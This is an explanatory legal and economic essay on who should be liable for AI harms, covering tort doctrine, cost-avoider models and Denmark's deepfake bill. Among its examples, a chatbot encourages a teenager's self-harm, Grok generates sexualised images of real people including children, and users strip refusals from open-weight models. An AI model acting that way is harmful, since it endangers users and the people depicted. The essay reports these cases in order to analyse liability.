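# Who should be liable for harm done with AI: developer, deployer, host or user

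## Four parties, two examples and the kinds of liability

Civil liability law determines who pays when one person's conduct harms another. If no rule shifts the loss to someone else, the victim bears it. In English-speaking countries, much of this law falls under tort, which covers wrongful injury outside contract. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes for tort law: compensating people for injuries, deterring conduct that may cause them, and punishing wrongdoers. Artificial intelligence makes each of these harder, because several companies and at least one private person usually contribute to what a system produces, and the victim may have dealt with none of them.

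### Two examples

This section uses two invented cases. In the first, a man uses a video app to make a realistic fake in which a nurse confesses to theft. The company that sells the app pays for access to a model that another company trained. The man posts the video on a social network, where it spreads, and the hospital dismisses the nurse.

In the second, a teenager talks for weeks with a chatbot. The chatbot encourages him to harm himself, and he does. Nobody publishes anything. The words pass from a company's servers to one person, who is both the user of the system and its victim. (Families in the United States have brought real lawsuits over facts like these.)

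### Who controls what

The developer trains a model or substantially modifies one, and controls the training data, the training process and the terms of release. The deployer runs an AI system in a service or in its own work, and controls who may use the system, for what, and under which instructions. A host, such as a social network, stores and shows material that other people supply, and controls what stays visible and how widely it spreads. The user prompts the system or publishes what it produced, and is often the only party who knows what the output is for. The first example involves all four parties. The second involves a user, a deployer and a developer (the last two may be one company), but no host.

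The party in this chain with the most control over a risk is not always the one that knows most about it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically able than developers. Users understand their own purposes but may know nothing of the model's flaws. They argue that placing all the liability on any one party makes it answer for things outside its knowledge and control. Their main concern is regulated businesses, such as banks, that use AI in good faith. The argument applies poorly to the man with the video app, because he knows the most important fact, that the confession is false.

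Statutes use the same words in other senses. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the definitions in the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation. A "provider" under the Act develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. That can cover the app company as well as the company that trained the model. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority, but not in "a personal non-professional activity", so a man acting on a private grudge is not one. He would apparently be one under the AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* says the bill's "deployer" includes developers and anyone who operates a product for personal use. The EU's Digital Services Act, the 2022 regulation on online intermediaries, defines a "recipient of the service" as anyone who uses a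 service to seek information or make it available, according to the text reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope and definitions*. That includes the man posting the video, whereas Reed and colleagues use "recipient" for someone like the nurse, who is affected by the output but had no part in producing it.

One company can hold several roles, and the social network X is the clearest case. The provider of X developed the chatbot Grok, and X has deployed it since 2024 to let people generate text and images, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). The developer, deployer and host are thus one business, and if the man in the first example had made his video there, there would have been two parties instead of four. The coding rules in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, classify parties in such cases by what they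 do. A platform whose own AI answers in public counts as the deployer of that AI, but an account that only publishes output someone else made does not.

Sorting out the roles matters in practice because a business with three of them has an obvious reason to describe itself by the one with the lightest duties. In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X asked Grok to undress and sexualise photographs of real people, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. X had by then filed three annual reports on the risks of its service without mentioning Grok in any of them. Vergnolle argues that Grok belonged in the reports because it was either part of X's service or a related system.

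### What each party can do, and when

The precautions that the four parties can take differ mostly in timing. Upstream measures are safety work done before an AI system generates or releases output. Downstream moderation means finding, labelling or removing material after someone has published it.

| Party | Before release or launch | When a prompt arrives | After publication or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
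| Developer | Filter training data, train the model to refuse, test it for misuse | Filter prompts and outputs, if the model runs on its own servers | Retrain the model, cut off a careless deployer |
| Deployer | Choose a suitable model, narrow what the service does, check ages | Block requests, watch for a user in crisis, bring in a person | Close the account, keep records that identify who made a video |
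| Host | Assess the risks of new features, build a reporting channel | Nothing, unless it also runs the AI system | Find, label or remove the material, slow its spread |
| User | Learn what the system gets wrong | Not ask for the fake | Not post it, or delete it |

The host's precautions come late for the nurse. Some people have usually seen a video by the time anyone reports it, and her employer needs to see it only once for the harm to be done. There is no downstream moderation in the teenager's case, so any protection from companies has to come from the developer and the deployer. The cheapest cost avoider, meaning the party able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost, may therefore differ between the two cases.

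Upstream work also includes more than filtering the output. Vergnolle's criticisms of Grok range from its training data to the size of its staff. According to internal documents, its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. The company is also accused of training Grok on abuse material and omitting "industry-standard guardrails". These last two claims are allegations, but they show how many separate decisions a court or regulator could examine.

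Developers take some measures to help the parties downstream. Mike Masnick reported in Techdirt's *deepfakes* section in August 2026 that Anthropic now watermarks the text its Claude models write, by making some word choices very slightly more likely than others, and that Google appears to do something similar. Masnick thinks this mainly burdens people who use the tools properly.

A developer can also give up its later precautions by releasing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, including by training away its refusals, and the developer can no longer filter prompts or close accounts to stop them.

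### Kinds of liability

Negligence makes a party liable only if it took less care than the law requires. The Congressional Research Service explains that under American law, a victim must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises. To prove causation, the victim must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the connection between them is direct enough, which typically means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the injury.

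The nurse would struggle with the last two elements if she sued the app company or the developer. She lost mainly her salary, and American courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims over purely economic loss than over bodily injury or property damage. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that courts should extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Her loss also depended on the man's decision to post the video and the hospital's decision to dismiss her. She has a better claim against the man himself for defamation, which covers false statements that harm a reputation. The teenager's injury is physical, so a suit on his behalf would depend more on how much care the companies took and whether the chatbot's words caused what he did.

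English lawyers have drawn a similar line. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body, published a statement on how existing law applies to unintended AI harms. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, a member of the group that supported the drafting, writes that, under the statement, developers and deployers are unlikely to be liable when bad actors misuse a system, unless the AI was obviously dangerous. They are likely to be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously, unless nobody could have foreseen it. On this view the companies have a good defence against the nurse and a weaker one against the teenager's family. The developer of a general-purpose model is less likely to be liable than the maker of a narrow application, because in most circumstances it will not be liable for uses it could not foresee. The statement is not law, and very few AI cases have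 reached the courts to test it. But Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

Strict liability is liability for harm caused, whether or not the party was careless. One form covers abnormally dangerous activities. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from blasting. The owner or the blaster pays even after taking reasonable precautions. Under products liability, the other main form, a victim need not prove that the seller was careless but must still prove that the product was defective when sold and that the defect caused the injury. The teenager's family would have to identify a defect in the chatbot and persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. That is doubtful for now in the United Kingdom, where strict product liability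 covers AI inside physical goods, such as robots, but probably not software on its own. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review the point.

Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect full damages from any one of the liable parties, and that party must then recover the others' shares from them. The law firm Kennedys' *The consequences of being even 1% liable* describes defendants who are very surprised to learn this. Victims often sue several parties at once. Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* reports that more than a dozen parents and their daughters sued a Pennsylvania private school and several unnamed AI companies over sexual deepfakes of at least 59 girls.

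Suppose a court puts the nurse's loss at €100,000 and holds the man 80 percent responsible, the app company 15 percent and the developer 5 percent. The man has no money, which makes him judgment-proof, a term that also covers people beyond a court's reach. If each party owes only its own share, the nurse collects €20,000 and bears the rest herself. Under joint and several liability, she can collect all €100,000 from the developer. The developer can then claim €15,000 from the app company, but still pays €85,000 for 5 percent of the blame unless the law spreads the man's unpaid share. Under some statutes, the shares do not depend on blame. The model American law in Open Casebook's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)* uses "pro rata" to mean equal parts, a third each for three defendants.

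Real percentages would be hard to establish. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) says it is difficult to prove each party's contribution when one company supplies the data, others train, fine-tune and deploy the model, and a user then does the harm. The paper suggests using the American law on cleaning up toxic sites as a model, which it describes as making each contributor liable for its share unless that contributor proves otherwise. Even if a court divides the loss, companies in the chain can shift it among themselves by contract, and Whittaker expects this to be the main way they do so, but the nurse has no contract with any of them.

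A safe harbour protects a party from liability as long as it meets stated conditions. Winston & Strawn's *What Is a Safe Harbor?* gives the example of the American copyright rule, which protects several kinds of service, including those that store information at the direction of their users. A host that loses the protection is not automatically liable. The nurse would still need a ground for suing the social network, such as defamation. A rule for stored material also does not obviously help the chatbot company, because the words that hurt the teenager did not come from another user.

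### Compensation, fines and removal

When people say that a company is "liable" for AI harm, they can mean any of three things. The first is that the company must compensate the victim for the amount of her loss, with the aim of putting her back in the position she was in before the harm. In the Congressional Research Service's example, someone who negligently causes $3,000 of property damage may have to pay the owner $3,000. The nurse's damages might cover lost wages and distress.

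A company owes a regulatory duty to the state. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes an investigation, opened in January 2026, into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, and whether it had submitted a risk report before doing so. Whether a company has breached a duty like this is a separate question from whether it has injured anyone. Victims also do not receive the fines. For example, the Commission's first penalty under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in late 2025, was partly for blue checkmarks that could expose people to scams, but none of that money compensates people who were scammed. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, with the support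 of the US government.

An order to remove material does not make the host pay damages, and it can be made without proof that the host was careless. The Digital Services Act covers the liability of hosts in Article 6 and orders to act against illegal content separately in Article 9 (Institute of European Media Law, *Digital Services Act*, 2022, contents list). A court can order a host to end an infringement even when the safe harbour protects the host from paying damages. An order in the nurse's case stops new viewers from seeing the video but does not give her the job back, and the teenager's case involves no material to remove.

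The three also give companies different reasons to act. A removal order costs a host little beyond the work of removal. A regulator can demand precautions before any harm occurs, but it has to know which ones to demand. A duty to compensate leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which has to pay if it chooses badly. The AI LEAD Act takes this last approach. It would let injured people and attorneys general sue developers, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act* stresses that the Act prescribes no particular steps in development.

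In practice the three kinds of liability overlap. American courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, according to an explainer in Lawfare, so a rule that legislators wrote for a regulator to enforce can also help a victim win damages. Some proposals combine remedies too. Florida's attorney general, who has accused OpenAI of facilitating a deadly shooting at Florida State University, wants heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

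## The economic case for choosing who pays

Many accidents would cost society more to prevent than to let happen. The economic approach to accident law therefore looks for the rule that minimizes the combined cost of accidents and precautions. The law professor Guido Calabresi helped develop this approach in the 1960s. According to Kennedy and Fisher's *Introduction to Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed* (2006), the central theme of his essays was that the law should give both the people who cause accidents and their victims reason to behave in the way best for society.

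In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) advised lawmakers to put the cost of a harm on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". If lawmakers don't know who that is, they should put the cost on whoever can most easily make a deal with the cheapest cost avoider to prevent the harm.

### A filter or moderators

Suppose an image model would cause 1,000 of harm in a year if nobody acted to prevent it. (The figures are invented and in thousands of dollars.) The developer can build a filter for 150 that prevents 80 percent of the harm. A host can spend 200 on moderation, which halves the remaining harm. The last two columns of the table cover a second case, in which 60 percent of the harm comes from copies of the model without the filter.

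| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Harm left | Total | Harm left, second case | Total, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Filter | 150 | 200 | 350 | 680 | 830 |
| Moderation | 200 | 500 | 700 | 500 | 700 |
| Both | 350 | 100 | 450 | 340 | 690 |

In the first case the filter alone is best. Adding moderation would cost 200 and prevent only 100 of harm. If the developer alone is strictly liable, it can pay 1,000 in damages, or 150 for the filter and 200 in damages, so it builds the filter. The host owes nothing, so it doesn't moderate, and the total cost is 350. If the host alone is strictly liable, it moderates, because that lowers its own costs from 1,000 to 700. The developer then has no reason to filter, and the total cost is 700. Victims are fully compensated under both rules, so the extra 350 benefits nobody. If only the users are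 liable and they have no money, neither company acts and the victims bear the whole 1,000.

The second case is realistic for an open-weight model, since users can strip out its safeguards. The filter now affects only 400 of the harm and prevents 320 of that. A strictly liable developer still builds the filter, for a total of 830, while a strictly liable host still moderates, for a total of 700. If the law must pick one party, the host is now the better choice. Using both precautions would give the best total, though only 10 lower than moderation alone, but making one company strictly liable gives the other no reason to act.

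Splitting the loss does not solve this. If each company pays half of the remaining harm, the developer filters only if the host does not moderate, and the host moderates only if the developer does not filter. A negligence rule can do better, because a court that knew the figures could require both precautions. A developer that left out the filter would then owe at least the 160 of harm that the filter would have prevented on top of moderation. That is more than the filter costs, so the developer would filter. By the same reasoning, the host would moderate, because it would otherwise owe at least 340.

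The developer could also keep the weights private, a precaution missing from the table. That would bring back the first case. A strictly liable developer pays 830 if it releases the weights and 350 if it does not, so it releases them only if the release is worth more than 480 to the developer itself. Much of the value of an open model goes to people who pay the developer nothing, so strict liability could stop a release that was good for society overall.

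### Strict liability, negligence and how much people do

Strict liability and negligence often lead to the same precautions. In the first example, a developer facing a negligence rule that requires the filter will build it, because spending 150 is cheaper than paying damages. The victims then bear the remaining 200 of harm, whereas under strict liability the developer would pay for it.

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that the choice between these rules affects how much of a risky activity people engage in. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care is not liable for the accidents that still happen, so he ignores the risk to pedestrians when he decides how far to drive. Under strict liability he pays for those accidents too, so he drives only when the trip is worth the risk. For businesses, the effect comes through prices. Taxi drivers who are liable only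 for carelessness charge fares that leave out the cost of the remaining injuries to pedestrians, so people take too many taxis.

Suppose the image model earns the developer 250 a year before it pays for the filter or any damages. Under negligence, the developer spends 150 on the filter, keeps 100 and continues to offer the model, even though the model's full cost to society is 350. Under strict liability, it would lose 100 a year, so it would have to raise its price, find a cheaper precaution or withdraw the model. If the model's total value to society is only 250, withdrawing it is the right result.

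The argument is strongest for victims who are strangers to the company, such as the nurse in the fake video. The teenager was a customer of the chatbot company, and customers can sometimes protect themselves by choosing a safer seller. In Shavell's example of food poisoning, restaurants have reason to be careful even without liability if diners know how risky each one is, because diners treat the risk as part of the price. But if diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for it, so all the restaurants stay careless. Chatbots look more like the second case, since few people can tell how one will behave after weeks of conversation.

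Strict liability corrects for customers' mistakes about risk by including the risk in the price. But Shavell noted an exception for losses that money cannot make good. A diner who underestimates the chance of dying will eat out too often even if the restaurant is strictly liable. Similarly, a family that underestimates the chance of a chatbot encouraging self-harm would use it too much even under strict liability.

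Victims can also take precautions. To keep them careful, the law can combine strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim recovers nothing. Drivers and pedestrians then both take care, and drivers drive the right amount, but pedestrians walk too much because someone else pays for their accidents. Under a negligence rule, pedestrians walk the right amount but drivers drive too much. Shavell proved that no liability rule that depends only on the parties' care and the harm done can get both amounts right, because each side would have to bear the whole loss, and a payment from one to the other cannot achieve that.

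The choice between the rules then depends on whose activity matters more. The nurse's case is easy, because the harm depended on her face and voice and not on any activity she could easily have reduced. A firm that relies on a chatbot for tax advice can check the answers or ask fewer questions, so there is a stronger case for leaving some of the loss with it.

Shavell assumes in his model that courts cost nothing to run and can tell whether a party took due care. The second is a strong assumption for AI, because under negligence a court has to find out what filter was possible, what it would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented. Under strict liability, the developer has to work these out instead, and it is probably better able to do so.

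### Defendants who cannot pay

The argument so far assumes that the liable party can pay for the harm. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) studied what happens when it cannot. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, since he loses everything either way. He takes too little care, and he takes on activities that he would avoid if he had to pay in full. Companies can be in the same position. In Shavell's example, an electric utility builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it has only $100 million to lose.

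Under strict liability in this model, people with very few assets take no care, and those with more assets take more care. Negligence works better over part of the range because taking due care removes the liability entirely, while under strict liability it only makes liability less likely. The filter example can illustrate this if the yearly harm is replaced with a single possible disaster that would cost 10,000. The chance of the disaster is 10 percent without the filter and 2 percent with it, so expected harm is still 1,000 without the filter and 200 with it.

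A company with assets of 1,600 would not build the filter under strict liability, because it expects to lose 182 with the filter (150 for the filter plus 2 percent of 1,600) and 160 without it. Under negligence it would build the filter, because it expects to lose 150 with it and 160 without it. A company with assets of 1,000 would not build the filter under either rule.

Negligence has this advantage only if a careless company must pay for the disaster whether or not the filter would have prevented it. If courts could tell which disasters the filter would have stopped, and charged the company only for those, the company would expect to lose 128 without the filter and would again choose not to build it.

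Shavell considered several remedies, including compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements, safety regulation and criminal penalties, and thought all of them imperfect. The one most relevant to AI is to make other parties liable as well. This reduces risk to the extent that those parties have assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A developer that runs the model for a small app company on its own servers may meet both conditions, while one that released its weights a year ago may have plenty of assets but little control.

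A similar problem arises inside firms, where vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work, however careful the employer was. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) reviewed the research and found agreement that this is more likely to benefit society when the possible damages far exceed what the employee owns. It also helps when the employer can supervise the employee. An employer that cannot do so may still have reason to do less of the risky work, because it now pays the full cost. Similarly, liability may not make an open-weight model safer after its release, but it can affect whether the developer releases the next one.

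### Victims who never recover

A company with plenty of money may escape liability because victims cannot find out whose model made a video, cannot prove it or cannot afford to sue. Economists have often treated this as the same problem as insolvency. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating the two problems, which need different remedies.

If one victim in ten recovers damages in the first case, the developer expects to pay 100 without the filter, a tenth of the harm. With the filter, it expects to pay 170, of which 20 is damages and 150 is the filter. It therefore leaves out a filter that would have prevented 800 of harm. It would also leave the filter out under a negligence rule, because the filter costs 150 and the expected damages without it are 100. A strictly liable host would not moderate either, because it would expect to pay 100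 without moderation and 250 with it.

The standard correction is to divide damages by the chance of recovery, which here is one in ten. The few victims who win then collect ten times their loss. The developer again faces 1,000 without the filter and 350 with it, so it builds the filter. Kraakman reports a similar proposal for corporate crime, in which the penalty would depend on the social cost and the chance of detection.

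Multiplied damages do not solve the problem of insolvency and can make it worse. A developer facing a single claim of 1,000, with a one in ten chance of being sued successfully, would need 10,000 to pay the multiplied award. The multiplier also has to match the chance of recovery, but larger awards would bring more lawsuits, which could raise that chance. If five victims in ten recovered instead of one and damages stayed at ten times the loss, the developer would expect to pay 5,000 without the filter and 1,150 with it. It would build the filter, but it might also withdraw a worthwhile service.

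Low awards have the same effect as rare ones. If courts value the loss at a tenth of its real amount, the developer's costs are again 100 without the filter and 170 with it. Kennedy and Fisher describe a dispute over how serious this problem is. The economist A. Mitchell Polinsky warned that if damages are too low, people will too often choose to harm others and pay for it. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell answered that courts need only estimate the average harm correctly for cases of that general type. Critics doubted that courts could cheaply estimate even the average. For a new kind of injury, such as a fake confession that spreads online, a court would have few earlier cases to average.

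A company can also affect how many of its victims recover damages. Kraakman describes work by the law professor Jennifer Arlen on firms whose staff commit crimes that are hard to detect. Closer monitoring lets a firm prevent more crimes, but it also produces evidence against the firm, so a strictly liable firm may monitor too little. A developer deciding whether to keep records of suspicious prompts faces the same trade-off. Kraakman discusses remedies such as protecting a firm's internal audits from use against it, and adding a penalty to strict liability for firms that fail to monitor.

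### When the companies can bargain

In the first case, making the host liable instead of the developer doubled the total cost. A deal between the two companies would have prevented this. The host expects to pay 700. If the developer built the filter, the host could stop moderating and expect to pay only 200, so it would gain by paying the developer anything less than 500 for the filter. Building the filter costs the developer 150, so any price between 150 and 500 would leave both companies better off. The total would fall to 350, the same as if the developer were liable. Who is liable would then affect only how much money each company ends up with.

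Economists trace this idea to Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which is about the harm that businesses do to others, such as a factory's smoke to its neighbours. Calabresi and Melamed accepted the logic but pointed out that it assumes everyone knows everything relevant and negotiating costs nothing. They compared this to a physicist assuming there is no friction. In the second case, a host that already moderates would gain only 10 from a deal for the filter, and the legal fees would probably be higher than that.

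The developer and the deployer are the most likely to bargain, because they already have a contract. If the law makes an app company liable, the company can demand a filter or a lower price from the developer, and can ask the developer to reimburse it for damages. If both can pay damages and can negotiate easily, it should matter little which of them the law holds liable. Kraakman reaches this conclusion about employers and employees in his survey, with insolvency as the main exception.

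Suppose the app company alone is liable and owns only 100. It loses that 100 whether the harm is 1,000 without the filter or 200 with it, so it would not pay the developer for the filter. The developer does not build it, and the victims bear 900 of the loss. Both companies may be content with this outcome. Letting victims sue the developer directly prevents it, because no contract between the companies can take away the victims' claim.

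Developers and hosts are less likely to reach an agreement. Videos from one model end up on many social networks, and one network carries videos from many models. If one host pays for a filter, the others benefit for free, so each has reason to wait for another to pay. Calabresi and Melamed count the cost of excluding such freeloaders among the costs of negotiating.

Victims are in the worst position to bargain. If nobody is liable, they bear a loss of 1,000 between them, and they would gain 800 by paying the developer 150 to build the filter. They will never do this, because victims like the nurse don't know in advance that they will be harmed, or with which app, and they have no way to find each other. If the law instead makes a company liable but chooses poorly between developer and host, the companies may be able to correct that choice by bargaining. Making some solvent company liable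 is therefore more important than which company it is, at least when the companies can deal with each other cheaply.

### Gatekeepers and platforms

The man who made the fake confession is the obvious person to sue, but he may have no money or be impossible to find. Gatekeeper liability falls on those who fail to withhold help from a wrongdoer. Kraakman developed the theory in 1986 with lawyers and accountants in mind, and Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006) applied it to the internet. The theory has four conditions. First, the misconduct must be serious, and penalties on the wrongdoer must be unable to deter it. Second, gatekeepers must have too little reason of their own to step in. Third, they must be able to stop the misconduct reliably, whatever else the wrongdoer tries. Fourth, the law must be able to get them to detect it at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered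 the burden on innocent third parties.

The nurse's case meets the first condition, and probably the second if the app earns money from every video. Detection is harder. Zittrain observed that online intermediaries would need to know the material on their systems well enough to judge whether it was true, which he called "no easy task". Unlike the host, the app company knows the video is artificial, because its own software made it. Neither company knows whether the nurse stole anything or whether she agreed to appear.

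Reliability is the condition that open-weight models threaten most. In his 1998 survey, Kraakman wrote that gatekeeping against deliberate wrongdoing depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can go around the honest gatekeepers. If the man can download a model without a filter, holding careful app companies liable will mainly lead him to go elsewhere. The host may then be the only gatekeeper left, as in the second numerical case. Zittrain foresaw a similar problem from file-sharing software that worked without a central service. He expected people whose interests were threatened to turn to software makers and demand programs that the makers could change or recall after a user had obtained them. Developers who release open weights have given up that ability.

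In more recent models, the gatekeeper is a business. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) models a platform that connects firms with users, where some of the firms are harmful. If the firms can pay for all the harm they do, there is no need to make the platform liable. If they cannot, making the platform liable for the unpaid part gives it reason to charge more for each interaction, which deters harmful firms, and to spend more on finding and blocking them. The best level of liability depends on whether interactions need the users' consent, how much of the harm users bear themselves, and whether others can observe the platform's efforts.

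An app company that sells access to a video model fits this quite well, because it can raise its price, check its customers and close accounts. A social network that charges nothing for posting has no price to raise, so it would have to rely on detection. A companion paper, *Platform Liability Rules* (Hua and Spier, 2023), adds that more consumers bring a platform more revenue from advertising and data but also increase the harm. This is Shavell's point about too much activity, applied to a setting where activity attracts more activity.

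Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, argue that economics no longer justifies a broad shield from liability for platforms. They write that platforms can profit from bad actors and that automated monitoring has made it more practical to stop those actors. They expect AI to make the question more urgent by giving bad actors new ways to do harm through platforms. Their claim is stronger than the formal models support, because in those models the value of platform liability depends on facts that differ between platforms.

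Liability can also harm the people it is meant to protect. *Platform Liability and Innovation*, by Madio, Lefouili and Jeon, models an online marketplace where some products infringe the rights of brand owners. Making the marketplace liable leads it to screen more, which should encourage brand owners to innovate. But if the marketplace also raises its commission, brand owners may innovate less than before. An AI developer could pass on its costs in much the same way. In the second case, a strictly liable developer pays 680 in damages even after building the filter, and at least 600 of that is for harm done with copies it no longer controls. If it recovers the money by charging more for the filtered version, customers who kept the filter will be paying for harm done by people who removed it.

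## Denmark's likeness bill and liability for publishing

Denmark plans to make it illegal to publish a realistic digital imitation of someone without that person's consent. The bill puts the main liability on whoever publishes the imitation and relies on EU law to make hosts take it down. Developers and deployers have no duties under the bill unless they publish an imitation themselves.

The plan began with an agreement on 26 June 2025 between the three governing parties and six others. That summer, the Ministry of Culture consulted on a first text, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret*, which was to take effect on 31 March 2026. In October it sent the European Commission a revised text, because EU countries must notify the Commission of draft rules on online services. The notification, Kulturministeriet's *Act amending the Copyright Act* (2025), covers a version that would have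 taken effect on 1 July 2026.

The plan missed both dates. Zenia Stampe, the culture minister, introduced a bill in parliament on 8 October 2026 and hoped it could take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The bill does not appear to have passed by early December. Stampe's party, the Social Liberals, was outside the government when it signed the 2025 agreement.

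The Danish Ministry of Culture's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* (2025), the text sent to the Commission, has about 50 pages of notes explaining how the rules should work. The 2026 bill keeps the draft's exception for satire and the limit on it, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The bill's rules on platforms may differ from the draft's, because the Commission objected to that part of the draft.

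### What the ban covers

Section 73a, the main provision, forbids making "realistic digitally generated imitations" of a person's physical characteristics available to the public without consent. These characteristics include appearance, voice and movements. Imitating just one of them, such as a distinctive voice, can be enough if people could mistake the imitation for the real person. "Digitally generated" covers simple editing software as well as AI, so it doesn't matter which kind of tool produced the nurse's fake confession.

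An imitation is realistic if people could confuse it with a real depiction of the person. According to the draft act's notes, the ban does not cover a person shown as an alien, or with neon green skin and pink eyes, but adding discreet fangs or elf ears may not be enough to exempt an imitation. The ban also does not cover a digital portrait in the style of a drawing or painting, because the ministry assumes that nobody would mistake it for reality.

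A clear label can exempt a video from the ban. The ministry writes that an imitation plainly labelled as digital will not normally cause enough confusion for the ban to apply, although elsewhere in the notes it says only that a label makes confusion less likely. A watermark that only software can detect would presumably not count, because viewers would not notice it. The rule gives private individuals a reason to label deepfakes that the EU's AI Act does not, because the Act requires only professional deployers to disclose them.

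The label rule also leaves a gap. If someone publishes a sexual deepfake of a neighbour labelled "made with AI", section 73a may not apply, because the image humiliates her without confusing anyone. Danish criminal law probably covers this case, since section 264e of the Criminal Code already punishes people who share material in which they have improperly manipulated someone's appearance. The penalty is a fine or up to six months in prison. If the material is sexual, making it is also an offence.

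Section 73a does not cover making an imitation or showing one at a private party. In its notes on the parallel rule for performers, the ministry explains that the harm from publication makes protection necessary. Limiting the rule to publication largely determines which parties the bill can reach, since developers and app companies usually do their part before anyone publishes an imitation.

### Satire and misinformation

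Section 73a exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, or criticism of society or of people in power. The exemption matters mainly for satire realistic enough to fool some viewers, because obvious jokes confuse nobody and so already fall outside the ban. It does not apply to misinformation that could specifically and seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests, such as their life, health, privacy, reputation or property.

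Examples in the draft act's notes include a realistic fake of the chief of police calling for vigilante justice and a fake of a public figure urging people to make large financial transactions. For harm to reputation, the possible damage has to be particularly serious, such as the loss of a job. It does not matter whether the publisher knew that the imitation was misinformation.

The publisher can include more false content when the joke is clearer. In a video, both the picture and the sound have to make the joke clear, because people often watch social media with the sound off. Politicians, senior officials and other public figures have to tolerate more than private citizens, in line with the case law of the European Court of Human Rights.

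Stampe concedes that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it. Her own experience illustrates the problem. Someone turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. B.T. reports that she finds such videos deeply intrusive, even if they end with the word "satire" or appear on a satire page. A video like that might well be legal under the 2025 draft.

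### Consent, fault and damages

The publisher has to prove that the person consented. Consent must be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person can later withdraw it for future publication. If the consent was part of a contract, withdrawing it does not by itself end the contract.

Protection lasts until 50 years after the year of the person's death. The ministry wanted to spare surviving relatives and protect the historical record, but thought permanent protection would restrict expression too much. The draft act applies copyright's inheritance rules to performers. Section 73a has no equivalent, so it is unclear who could consent to an imitation of an ordinary person who has died.

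A breach does not require intent, so someone who posts the nurse's video believing it is real still breaches section 73a. Apparently, so does everyone who passes it on in public. A breach carries no criminal penalties, because the draft excludes section 73a from the parts of the Copyright Act that impose fines and prison sentences.

Section 83 of the Copyright Act requires anyone who infringes intentionally or negligently to pay a reasonable fee for the use, plus compensation for any further harm. A court can also award compensation for non-financial harm. The draft extends section 83 to performers but not to other people, who would have to claim under general civil law. It does not settle whether a publisher who took reasonable care would owe them anything. A court might therefore order the removal of an innocent publisher's post without awarding the victim any money.

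Danish law already gives some people a claim over the use of their picture. The ministry cites a 2010 Supreme Court judgment for the principle that both celebrities and private individuals can sometimes get compensation for non-financial harm. The courts developed that principle without a statute, and section 73a would supplement it.

### Stronger protection for performers

Section 65a forbids publishing realistic digital imitations of an artistic performance without the performer's consent. An AI-generated song in a famous singer's voice falls under this section. A fake television interview with the same singer falls under section 73a, because an interview is not an artistic performance. The draft also protects people who perform something other than a literary or artistic work, such as acrobats and magicians. Danish law has traditionally left them out.

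| | Section 73a | Section 65a |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Everyone, including foreign nationals | Performers who are citizens or residents of a European Economic Area country |
| Parody | Legal, unless it is seriously dangerous misinformation | Legal under copyright's parody exception, after weighing the performer's interests |
| Collective licensing | No | Yes |
| Damages | General civil law | Fee and compensation under section 83, if the infringer was at fault |
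| Duties of platforms | Removal duties under the Digital Services Act | The same duties, plus section 52c of the Copyright Act |

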